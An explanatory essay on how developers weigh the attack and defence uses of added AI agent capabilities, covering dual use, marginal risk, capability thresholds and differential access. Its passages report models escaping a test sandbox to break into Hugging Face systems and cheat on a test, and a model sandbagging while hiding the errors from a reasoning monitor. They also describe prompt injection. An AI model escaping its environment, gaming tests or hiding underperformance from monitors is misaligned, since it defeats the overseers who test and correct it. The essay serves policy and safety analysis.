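# Weighing the offensive and defensive uses of new AI agent capabilities

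## Agents, added capabilities and dual use

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take a series of actions towards a goal. A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent asked to repair a broken program opens the files, edits the code, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again. Anthropic's Claude Code works this way, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of general-purpose AI for policymakers, lists it among its examples of agents.

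Developers make agents more useful by adding capabilities to the model: tools, memory that lasts between sessions, or more autonomy (doing more without a person approving or guiding each step). Each added capability can help both the people who protect computer systems and the people who attack them, so a developer has to decide what to add, for whom and within what limits.

### What an agent consists of

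The model is a trained network that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot open a file or visit a website on its own. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions and manages its steps. The instructions include the developer's standing rules and the user's request. Tools are the programs the agent can operate, such as a web browser or a code editor. Persistent memory is information that the agent stores in one session and uses in later ones.

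*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how these parts work together. The user's request goes to the model, which names an action, such as running a piece of code. The software around the model carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats.

A model only proposes actions. If it writes a command to delete a database, the database is unaffected unless a scaffold connects the model to a terminal that runs the command. Su and colleagues make the general point that a language model on its own affects the world only through text, while an agent can change its surroundings directly and may control computing power, data or money.

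Scaffolds also affect how well a model performs. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, advises anyone testing a model's hacking ability to give it the tools a human expert would use, because a debugger or a code interpreter may improve its results significantly. A scaffold also gives attackers new ways to reach the model. Once an agent reads web pages, anyone who writes one of those pages can put text in front of the model.

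For these reasons, an agent's risk depends on the whole system and not only on the model. A developer that tests a model and later connects it to a browser has not yet tested the resulting agent. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for estimating AI risk, treats risk as something that can change with the conditions of deployment even when the model stays the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for safe design of an agent's prompts, tools and environment in addition to a safe model.

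### A coding agent and three decisions

A hypothetical developer sells a coding agent with a terminal, the window where programmers type commands to a computer. The agent currently works in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it can reach only a short list of approved websites. It keeps nothing when a session ends, and it asks the programmer before running any command with lasting effects. Customers find these limits tiresome, and the developer has three decisions to make.

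A developer could give an agent open network access, so that it can download any software package, read any documentation and test code against live services. The developer could give the agent lasting memory, so that what it learned about a customer's code on Monday is still available on Thursday. Or the developer could let the agent run unsupervised for hours, so that a programmer can hand over a job in the evening and find it done in the morning. The developer can make these decisions separately, though their effects may combine.

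Real companies face the same choices. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it included a terminal but limited the terminal's network access, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). (A system card is a developer's published report on a product's tests, risks and safeguards.)

### Dual use, from export control to AI

The term "dual use" comes from export control. Many goods are equally useful to a factory and an army, and governments wanted to trade in them without arming hostile states. SIPRI (2021), the Stockholm peace research institute, traces the first EU legislation on dual-use exports, in 1994, to European discussions in the 1980s and early 1990s. The EU updated the legislation in 2009 and again in 2021. The present regulation covers items with both civil and military uses, including software and technology. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Dual-use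 export controls*, a company that wants to export a listed item must apply for an authorisation and tell the authorities who will use the item, in which country and for what. The authorities need these details because inspecting the item would not show how the buyer will use it.

In writing on AI, the term "dual-use" has widened from capabilities with both civil and military uses to those with both protective and harmful uses. The standard example in computer security is finding a flaw in software. Suppose an agent reads a web server's code and finds that it accepts input it should reject. A maintainer who learns of the flaw writes, tests and releases a fix, while a criminal writes a program to exploit it and looks for servers still running the old version. Up to the moment of discovery, both have done the same work, and they may have typed the same request. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points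 out that an attacker can pose as a programmer who wants to fix the flaws, and that a company may be unable to refuse every such attacker without also refusing honest programmers. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* also notes that restricting harmful uses can slow down the people trying to find flaws first.

Attackers and defenders do different work once a flaw is found, and finding it does not guarantee a repair. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno's guide for the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

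Dual use also comes in degrees. For chemistry and biology, the U.S. AI Safety Institute sorts tasks by how much legitimate use they have. It classes reviewing scientific literature as "mixed dual-use", automating laboratory work as "high-impact dual-use", and helping to spread a pathogen or poison as "predominantly harmful". Network access, memory and long unsupervised runs would surely fall at the mixed end of a similar scale. Nearly every customer of the coding agent has an innocent reason to want them, so a developer cannot simply refuse to provide them as it might refuse to help with a weapon.

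American policy then broadened the term. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly applicable model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples include helping non-experts make weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and letting the model evade human control through deception. The last is a different kind of danger because it doesn't involve one user applying a capability protectively and another using it to cause harm.

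### Three routes to harm

An added capability can do harm when the user misuses the agent, an outsider hijacks it, or the agent takes an action that nobody intended. OpenAI used much the same division in its *Operator System Card* (2025) to assess Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. It considered what happens if the user, the website or the model is "misaligned".

With open network access, the coding agent could be misused by a customer who directs it at another company's servers and asks it to find a way in.

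Hijacking usually means prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content an agent reads so that the agent will follow them. It works because the model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell them apart. For example, a page of documentation might contain an instruction to send the customer's private files to a stranger, and the customer, who has done nothing wrong, may never see it.

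Agents can cause unintended harm even without an attacker. OpenAI ran Operator's model without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Five of them were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. More capable agents can cause unintended harm on a larger scale. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

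Strictly speaking, dual use concerns only misuse, where the same ability can serve both a defender and a criminal. Defenders don't benefit when a web page hijacks an agent or when an agent sends emails to the wrong address. Misuse, hijacking and agent errors also call for different remedies. Checking customers' identities may keep a criminal from using a coding agent, but a hospital's security team can pass every check and still have its agent hijacked.

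Many frameworks nonetheless treat all three routes to harm together, which is practical because some safeguards cover more than one. In its card for a later version, o3 Operator, OpenAI lists asking the user for confirmation as a safeguard against both prompt injection and the model's own mistakes. But confirmation does little when the user intends harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute separates the categories more strictly than most, and its draft covers deliberate misuse but leaves accidents to other guidance. Comparing two frameworks on "the risk of agents" therefore requires first checking which routes each one covers.

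### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better a person or an agent performs a task with a given capability than without it. To measure it, researchers can give one group of people an AI system and another group only the internet, then compare the results. The results depend heavily on the task, and a large uplift on one step can disappear over the whole job. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the several stages of the work.

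Uplift concerns performance, while risk also depends on how often people try and how much damage follows. *CENTRY* defines risk as expected harm over a set period, which is the sum of each possible outcome's probability multiplied by the harm it would do. Absolute risk is this total, and marginal risk is the part that a capability adds beyond the risk from what people could already do by other means.

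The two can lead to opposite conclusions, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows. In it, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year at each of two kinds of attack, and each success costs the victim $50,000.

| Kind of attack (invented figures) | Success without the agent | Success with the agent | Absolute risk per year | Marginal risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through long-known flaws | 38% | 40% | $20 million | $1 million |
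| Through newly found flaws | 1% | 6% | $3 million | $2.5 million |

Attacks through long-known flaws do far more damage in total, but free scanning tools already do nearly all of the work in them, so the agent adds little. For this reason, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) claims that a model adds minimal risk if it merely reproduces what is already cheap and accessible. A developer that looked only at absolute risk would wrongly focus its safeguards on attacks through long-known flaws.

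Percentages can mislead as well. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. In the invented table, the agent raises losses from long-known flaws by about 5% and multiplies losses from new ones by six. If attackers tried the long-known flaws 10,000 times a year instead of 1,000, that 5% would add $10 million in losses, four times as much as the sixfold increase.

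Estimates of marginal risk are rough in practice. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives the example of a capability that automates a task taking up 20% of an attacker's time. The attacker can then carry out 25% more attacks in the same period, so the marginal risk is a quarter of the existing losses. The institute adds that the additional targets may be harder to break into, which would lower the figure, and that attacks that take less time may attract more attackers, which would raise it. Marginal risk also differs between attackers, because a novice and a state intelligence service start with very different resources.

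The result of such a calculation depends on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, lists human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, and the company's own previous model as possible baselines. OpenAI used something close to the last of these for Operator. It identified the use of a screen, mouse and keyboard as the new capability, picked the two dangerous-capability tests that this could plausibly affect, and rated Operator "Low" on both, the same as the underlying GPT-4o model. A new capability can also make an agent worse at some things. On one small step, creating a Bitcoin wallet, Operator succeeded in 10% of attempts and GPT-4o in 86%, because Operator had to read long strings of characters off a screen and often misread them.

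The most contested question is whether the baseline should include AI that is already on the market. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds developers inconsistent about specifying which they use. Suppose five companies release agents one after another, and each raises the success rate for the newly found flaws in the table by one percentage point. Each release adds $0.5 million a year compared with its predecessor, which looks tolerable. Compared with a world without any of these agents, though, annual losses have risen from $0.5 million to $3 million. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparison with earlier open-weight releases a "slippery slope" for this reason. However, a baseline that excludes existing AI could lead a developer to hold back an agent even when a rival's agent already gives attackers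 the same help. That may protect nobody while honest customers go without.

Marginal risk is also a more natural measure for misuse than for the other routes to harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no baseline without AI. Much the same is true of prompt injection, because without an agent there is nothing to hijack. Ordinary mistakes, however, can sensibly be compared with those of the programmer who would otherwise have done the work, since programmers also sometimes delete the wrong file.

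### Four views of the decision

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about what the developer of the coding agent should do. Supporters of capability thresholds want it to commit in advance to stronger safeguards once tests show that the agent has reached a stated level of ability. Advocates of differential access want it to control who can use a new capability, starting with defenders, so that they gain more from it than attackers. Those who favour least privilege, the security rule that a system gets only the permissions its task needs, want to limit what the agent can do regardless of who uses it. Proponents of wide release think restrictions mainly hold back defenders, because they expect attackers to find a substitute anyway, often an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

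## The case for capability thresholds

A launch is a bad time for a developer to decide how much danger it will accept, because competitors have already shipped, customers are waiting, and the people who built the new feature want to see it used. Supporters of capability thresholds want the developer to decide months earlier. The developer would write down which abilities would make severe harm much easier and which safeguards it would need before releasing a system that has them, then test each new system against these criteria.

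Testing abilities has a practical advantage over watching for misuse because a developer can do it before anyone outside the company uses the system. Misuse shows up only after release, and it is too late to add safeguards after a successful attack on a power grid. Thresholds also spare most products from special restrictions, since developers can freely add tools and memory to an agent that falls well below the threshold. And when the threshold is public, employees, journalists and governments can object if a developer crosses it without doing what it promised.

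### From threat model to release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy on severe harm, by which it means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI capability against this standard: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research).

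The process begins with a threat model, an account of how a particular ability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model released in September 2026, gives three such scenarios for cybersecurity: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions. For each, OpenAI assesses whether the model reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs.

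The developer next sets the threshold, the level of ability at which the threat becomes serious. OpenAI tracks an ability only if, among other conditions, the harm is "net new", meaning that attackers could not have done the same thing at the same scale or cost with tools such as those available in 2021. OpenAI is therefore comparing the harm with what attackers could do without today's AI.

Testers then try to get as much out of the model as a capable attacker could. They use its highest settings, a version that hardly ever refuses, and the best scaffold they have. OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance a score on each that would suggest the model has crossed a threshold. Experts can follow up with longer investigations. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the model has crossed the threshold based on all the evidence, not just the scores.

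If a model has reached a capability threshold, OpenAI needs safeguards, and it plans separately for malicious users and for a model that causes harm on its own. Against malicious users, it can train the model to refuse, monitor use, or restrict access. Against a misbehaving model, it can also design the system so that the model lacks the connections or permissions it would need to cause the harm. An advisory group reviews a written report on how well the safeguards work and recommends release, further testing, or different conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

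A substantial change to a product can restart the process even when the model stays the same. OpenAI's examples include releasing the model's weights and adding "significant new features", if the earlier reports no longer apply as a result. Network access, lasting memory and long unsupervised runs could all qualify.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model, and against misaligned behaviour before using it widely inside the company.

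A model is Critical if it can use tools to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise new kinds of attack on such targets and carry them out from start to finish. OpenAI regards High as an increase in an existing danger and Critical as an unprecedented danger. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, and in the 2025 text OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified what a Critical standard of protection would be.

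The High and Critical levels differ by degree. In an account of its security plans, OpenAI described High models as able to develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems through unknown flaws, or to help meaningfully with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites. An agent that develops such an attack against one server is High, and one that does so against many critical systems without human guidance is Critical. Someone must therefore decide how many systems count as "many".

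### Other ways to draw the line

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one critical level for help with cyberattacks. A model reaches it if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. This definition is closer to what people care about than a description of the model's abilities, but it is harder to test. An evaluator can check whether an agent broke into a browser, but expected harm also depends on how many attackers there are and what they could already do. DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below the critical level to leave time to prepare safeguards.

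The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had formal thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, but none for cyber operations. Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate and planned to ask experts how much models might both worsen and reduce cyber threats. Omitting a threshold is defensible if nobody yet knows where a sensible one would be, but it also means that a model can become much better at hacking without triggering any commitment made in advance.

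Under the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines (NIST AI 800-1, revised in January 2025), developers set their own thresholds based on marginal risk. The developer lists the kinds of people who might misuse the model and what each would try to do. It then estimates what they could achieve with and without the model, and manages the added risk. A model with modest scores on a hacking test may therefore add a good deal of risk if it lets people attempt an attack they could not attempt before.

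OpenAI keeps its capability threshold fixed and considers marginal risk later, when deciding how to respond to a system that has crossed it. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and OpenAI remains more protective than the rival. Under this rule, OpenAI's safeguards could fall towards those of its least careful competitor but not below them.

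The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk analysis of July 2025 separates three things that the American frameworks tend to combine: the environment in which the system runs, the source of the threat (such as a malicious person or the AI itself), and the capability that would enable the harm. It then sets a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk. Models between the two need stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the analysis calls for suspending its development or release. None of the models the laboratory tested in 2025 crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, but that result is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

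The Shanghai scheme suits agents well because an added capability can change the environment an agent works in without changing the model's skill. A coding agent may be equally good at finding flaws in a sandbox and on the open internet, but it can reach a stranger's server only from the open internet.

### The GPT-6 Astra decision

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in the unreleased model. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later.

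The evidence included automated tests and work by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models. The comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software of the kind OpenAI uses in its own internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
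| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete long attack scenarios at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In tests that mattered more for the Critical rating, OpenAI's own experts had Astra attack a widely used web browser and the core of an operating system, both with strong protections. The experts supervised for safety but gave Astra no ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took 12 more hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

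Irregular's results were less dramatic. Its testers saw no successful attack on a fully protected target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. They did find serious flaws, including one in a widely deployed open-source database that was still present in the latest release, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular kept the model off the public internet, while OpenAI's experts gave it web access and up to 64 helper agents. The targets also differed, so the results cannot show how much the extra tools mattered. Together, the two sets of results support a rating of Critical, but only as a judgement about a handful of systems, because neither measured how the model performs against "many".

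Irregular also estimated that each success cost about a third as much in model fees as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol. This matters for marginal risk even where both models can carry out an attack, because the same budget pays for more attacks.

#### Tools and access

When it announced the rating, OpenAI wrote that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". In the browser test, that meant the target's source code, software for examining programs, the web, the helper agents and more than a day of running time. Someone who uses Astra in an ordinary chat window has none of these. OpenAI still applies the rating to the model itself, because an attacker could assemble the necessary tools and access.

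OpenAI therefore assumes during testing that the attacker has tools, but when it designs safeguards, it can withhold tools to reduce the risk. For example, it leaves its new monitoring for misaligned behaviour out of one programming interface because Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. A developer cannot bring a model below Critical by releasing it without a terminal, but it can argue that this version needs less protection.

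#### What OpenAI held back

At launch OpenAI limited Astra to defensive work such as reviewing code for security, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. It blocked large-scale automated searches for flaws and the building of multi-step attacks for everyone outside its programme of vetted users. The restrictions had a large effect. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration that a flaw can be exploited, against 92% for Daybreak Blue, the tier for vetted defenders. (In November those defenders also got a specialised model, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces.)

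OpenAI also trained Astra to resist users who try to talk it out of its restrictions. Astra refused 91.5% of such requests for cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards have to deal with the requests Astra doesn't refuse. To test for misbehaviour without a malicious user, OpenAI recreated the conditions in which its models had broken into Hugging Face in July. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after forbidden targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra did so in none. Another system reads Astra's reasoning and actions as it works and can pause a task. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

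#### Did the threshold bind?

The August finding led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and to keep a large training run for future versions on hold until 28 August. A company seems unlikely to do this with its most valuable product without some prior commitment, although the Hugging Face break-in had given OpenAI another strong reason.

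The record is weaker when measured against the 2025 text. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls, which is less than the halt the text appears to require. OpenAI could fairly reply that the halt was to last only until it had specified adequate safeguards. But it had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The 2025 text gives no Critical standard that an outsider could use to check Astra's safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, called even the High standard "super vague" and found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

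OpenAI had defined in advance which capability would require a response, but left itself to judge whether the response was adequate at the time, when the pressure to release is strongest. A critic can conclude that thresholds do not constrain developers, and a supporter can conclude that OpenAI should also have defined an adequate response in advance.

OpenAI soon gave a second model its Critical rating. On 22 September it had rated GPT-6 Sol, a lower-cost alternative to Astra, High for cybersecurity. The GPT-6.2 system card of 17 November rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. GPT-6.2 Astra also reached High for AI self-improvement, which GPT-6 Astra had not. OpenAI markets GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work, so a level once meant for an unprecedented danger now applies to an ordinary product.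 The rating now matters less to customers than the safeguards that come with it.

### What tests before release can miss

Testing can prove that a model is able to carry out an attack, but not that it is unable to. If OpenAI's experts had stopped the browser test after a day, they would have recorded a failure. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because better prompts, longer runs or a different scaffold could reveal more capability. This matters most for a model that scores just below a threshold. The developer could release it with light safeguards, and six months later someone could write a scaffold that raises it above the threshold.

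Developers have two answers to this. The first is to leave a margin. Suppose, for illustration, that new scaffolds have tended to raise scores by a fifth. A developer that regards 50% on some test as dangerous should then act at about 42%. DeepMind's alert thresholds follow the same reasoning. The second is to tighten controls unless dangerous abilities can be ruled out, as OpenAI did in August when it could not rule out Critical abilities. Neither helps much once a developer has published a model's weights, because it can no longer add safeguards to the copies.

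Web access causes a different problem, because an agent that can browse may find the published solution to a test, and its score then partly measures its ability to search. Testers can take the agent offline, but they are then testing a weaker agent than the one customers will use. The latest version of ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks that involve turning known flaws into working attacks, keeps the agent offline and prevents it from installing software. OpenAI says these restrictions are meant to prevent cheating and escapes. Astra therefore had no open network access when it earned the 42.4% score that Android Central reports.

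A model tested offline can still recall what it saw in training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built from 41 known flaws in a browser component, but in one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different published one that it remembered. OpenAI concluded that the scores might be too high and built a second version from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On that version, Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Tests that require unknown flaws are the best way to avoid contamination, since neither the web nor the training data contains the solution, but they are slow and need experts to check them.

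Tests also become less useful as models improve. A score of 100% shows only that the test was too easy, and OpenAI has retired two tests that it used to identify High models. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the UK's AI Security Institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On a programming test, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably would not be able to detect covert sandbagging reliably.

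Astra did this when instructed to, but it hid nothing when OpenAI only mentioned that a monitor was watching. Sandbagging also cannot cast doubt on the Critical rating, because a model cannot fake a working attack. But it weakens every finding that a model is below a threshold, including the finding that Astra was below High for AI self-improvement. Thresholds are therefore most reliable for models that have clearly crossed them and least reliable for those that developers would like to release with few restrictions.

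### Harm without benefit

A capability threshold measures what attackers could do with a model, but not what defenders would gain from it. A model that helps both equally crosses the threshold at the same point as one that gives attackers the same help and defenders none. The abilities that made Astra Critical were also immediately useful to defenders. After the browser and operating-system tests, OpenAI had the model write reports and patches for the flaws it had found, and sent the findings to the maintainers.

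OpenAI replies that crossing a threshold triggers safeguards and does not forbid release. In the *Preparedness Framework*, it maintains that reducing risk generally does not require making a model less capable. The company then considers defensive benefit when it chooses safeguards, and may, for instance, give vetted users a less restricted version. OpenAI also measures how much the safeguards hinder defenders. With Daybreak Blue, Astra completed all the tasks in a test of finding, analysing and patching flaws.

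Defenders outside the vetted group lose useful help. A maintainer often needs to show that a flaw can be exploited before anyone will treat it as urgent, and the standard version almost never helps with that. OpenAI expected the launch safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wants, and warned that they may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

The reply shows that thresholds are compatible with helping defenders, but not that they give defenders' interests any weight. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework doesn't limit how much defensive work the safeguards may block. A developer could fully meet its commitments by refusing nearly every security request. Supporters of thresholds can accept this and add a second test that requires the developer to report how much defensive work its safeguards block and to justify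 the loss. OpenAI already publishes some of the figures this test would need.

### What the coding agent's developer should do

On this view, the developer should test the agent with the new features before deciding whether to offer them. Network access, lasting memory and unsupervised running can each be on or off, which makes eight versions of the agent. It makes sense to start with the version that has all three on, using the best scaffold available and allowing plenty of time to work. If that version stays far enough below the High threshold to leave a margin for later improvements, the developer can release all three features. It should test again when the model or the scaffold changes substantially.

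If that version crosses the threshold, the developer can switch the features off one at a time to find out which ones matter. If the agent reaches High only when it can run for hours, for example, the developer could offer network access and memory now and hold back long runs until it has safeguards for them.

The model may also have crossed the capability threshold before the developer adds any features, as GPT-6.2 Sol has. Switching features off will not change the rating, so the developer needs strong safeguards and has to check that they still work with each new feature. For example, a monitor that examines each session separately would miss a harmful operation built over several sessions from steps that look permissible individually. OpenAI warns that users can do this, and giving the agent memory across sessions makes it easier.

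Thresholds are much less useful for smaller harms. An agent far below High can still delete a customer's database while running unsupervised overnight, or send private files to a stranger after reading a malicious web page. Neither harm is close to thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the developer could pass every threshold test and still not know whether to leave the agent unsupervised.

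## The case for giving defenders access first

Advocates of differential access think that who uses a model matters at least as much as its score on a test of dangerous capabilities, which is the same for every user. An agent that can break into a hospital's network is valuable to the hospital's security team but dangerous in the hands of an extortion gang. Advocates therefore want developers to give defenders such capabilities early and with few restrictions, while everyone else waits or gets a more limited version.

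Much of the case for giving defenders access first depends on timing. Attackers will probably obtain any new ability sooner or later, from a rival's product, a stolen model or one they can download. If maintainers have already fixed a flaw everywhere by then, attackers can't exploit it. A lead of a few months can therefore do lasting good, and a developer that refuses everyone access wastes it by turning away the people who would have made the repairs.

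In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) say they coined the term "differential access" in a May 2025 report. They meant it to cover both early access for a chosen few and the help defenders may need from a developer to use what it gives them.

### The 2025 framework

In the 2025 report, Ee and co-authors complained that developers often judge a capability by its harmful uses alone. Developers seldom ask whether important defenders could adopt it safely, so some organisations go without tools they could have handled. Withholding a capability from everyone can also create an "offensive overhang", in which hostile states and capable criminals acquire similar abilities by other routes while defenders have neither the tools nor practice in using them.

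Their framework has six steps. The developer first assesses what the model can do for attack and defence, including what others could get it to do with a better scaffold. It then sets a goal, which should be as specific as possible. "Fewer flaws in open-source software" could justify helping almost anyone, while "fewer flaws in code before its release" points to the people who write the code and the platforms they use. Third, the developer rates the possible defenders and selects some, and fourth, it chooses one of three approaches. The last two steps cover the organisation's strategy and the technical controls, such as identity checks and monitoring.

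| Approach | Suitable capabilities | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk ones, such as those that open models already offer | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Little oversight |
| Manage Access | Medium-risk ones, and some higher-risk ones | Users in tiers, according to how far the developer trusts them | Complicated to run, and may favour rich organisations |
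| Deny by Default | The highest-risk ones, such as those that would give a small gang the powers of a state | A few selected defenders | Leaves other defenders unprepared |

To choose between them, the developer rates the model on a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model that scores 2 on one kind of task and 5 on another counts as a 5. The developer also considers each defender's maturity, meaning how well it protects itself and how readily it can use new tools. The more capable the model, the more mature a defender must be to get it. A fairly dangerous model might go to cloud companies and security firms but not to small businesses.

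Differential access needs much the same tests as capability thresholds and has the same weaknesses. A developer that underestimates what its model can do may give everyone access to a capability it should have offered to only a few.

The framework also ranks defenders by how many people depend on them. Makers of operating systems come near the top because they are both important and well protected. Water and power companies are just as important but often lack security staff, so they need help before they can safely use a powerful agent. Independent security researchers come after both groups.

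Four example schemes show how this could work:

- Start-ups and established vendors get early access and financial incentives to build protection for critical infrastructure (Promote Access).
- A large number of vetted researchers can use the model to write demonstration attacks, under monitoring, to make open-source software safer (Manage Access).
- A small group of major software and security organisations works with AI developers to find and repair flaws quickly (Manage Access).
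- A government or other operator keeps a very capable system to itself and uses it to run realistic test attacks for organisations that want them (Deny by Default).

The last of these schemes lets an organisation benefit from a capability without holding it, which matters for defenders who could not keep a powerful agent safe.

### How a few defenders can protect many

Some defenders look after software that everyone uses, so giving access to only a few organisations can be less unfair to the rest than it sounds. A small game-theoretic model, in which the attacker responds to what the defenders do, uses invented numbers to illustrate how much difference this can make.

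Suppose 1,000 organisations run the same program. A criminal group would have to spend $200,000 searching the program for a usable flaw. If it found one, it would make $1,000 from each organisation, or $1 million in all. With a 50% chance of success, the group's expected revenue is $500,000, so it goes ahead.

Now an AI developer gives its agent only to the program's maintainer. The maintainer repairs most of the flaws, and the group's chance of finding one falls to 10%. The search is then worth only $100,000, less than it costs, so the group leaves the program alone. All 1,000 organisations are safer, although none has used the agent.

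If the developer had instead given the agent to 500 of the organisations, and each had protected itself completely, the search would still be worth $250,000, half of the $500,000 that the other 500 could yield, and the group would attack them. In general, the group attacks if *p* × *n* × *g* is greater than *c*, where *p* is its chance of finding a flaw, *n* the number of exposed organisations, *g* the gain from each and *c* the cost of searching. An organisation that protects only itself reduces *n* by one, while the maintainer reduces *p* for every organisation.

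The result depends on several assumptions. The maintainer must finish the repairs before the group starts searching, and the organisations must install them. The group must also care about profit, since a state that wants one particular ministry's files may spend far more to get them than they would sell for. The group must have no equally good target elsewhere, or the harm will move to users of another program. And the maintainer must neither abuse the agent nor let anyone steal access to it.

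The cost of searching must also stay high. If the group later gets a similar agent that cuts the cost of a search to $50,000, even a 10% chance of success is worth paying for. Early access then protects the 1,000 organisations only if the maintainer has used the extra time to reduce that chance to below 5%.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began its programme as a pilot in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* presented it alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that could work on complex tasks for hours or days. Individuals could pass an automated identity check to get fewer refusals on security work, while a limited set of organisations got more permissive models.

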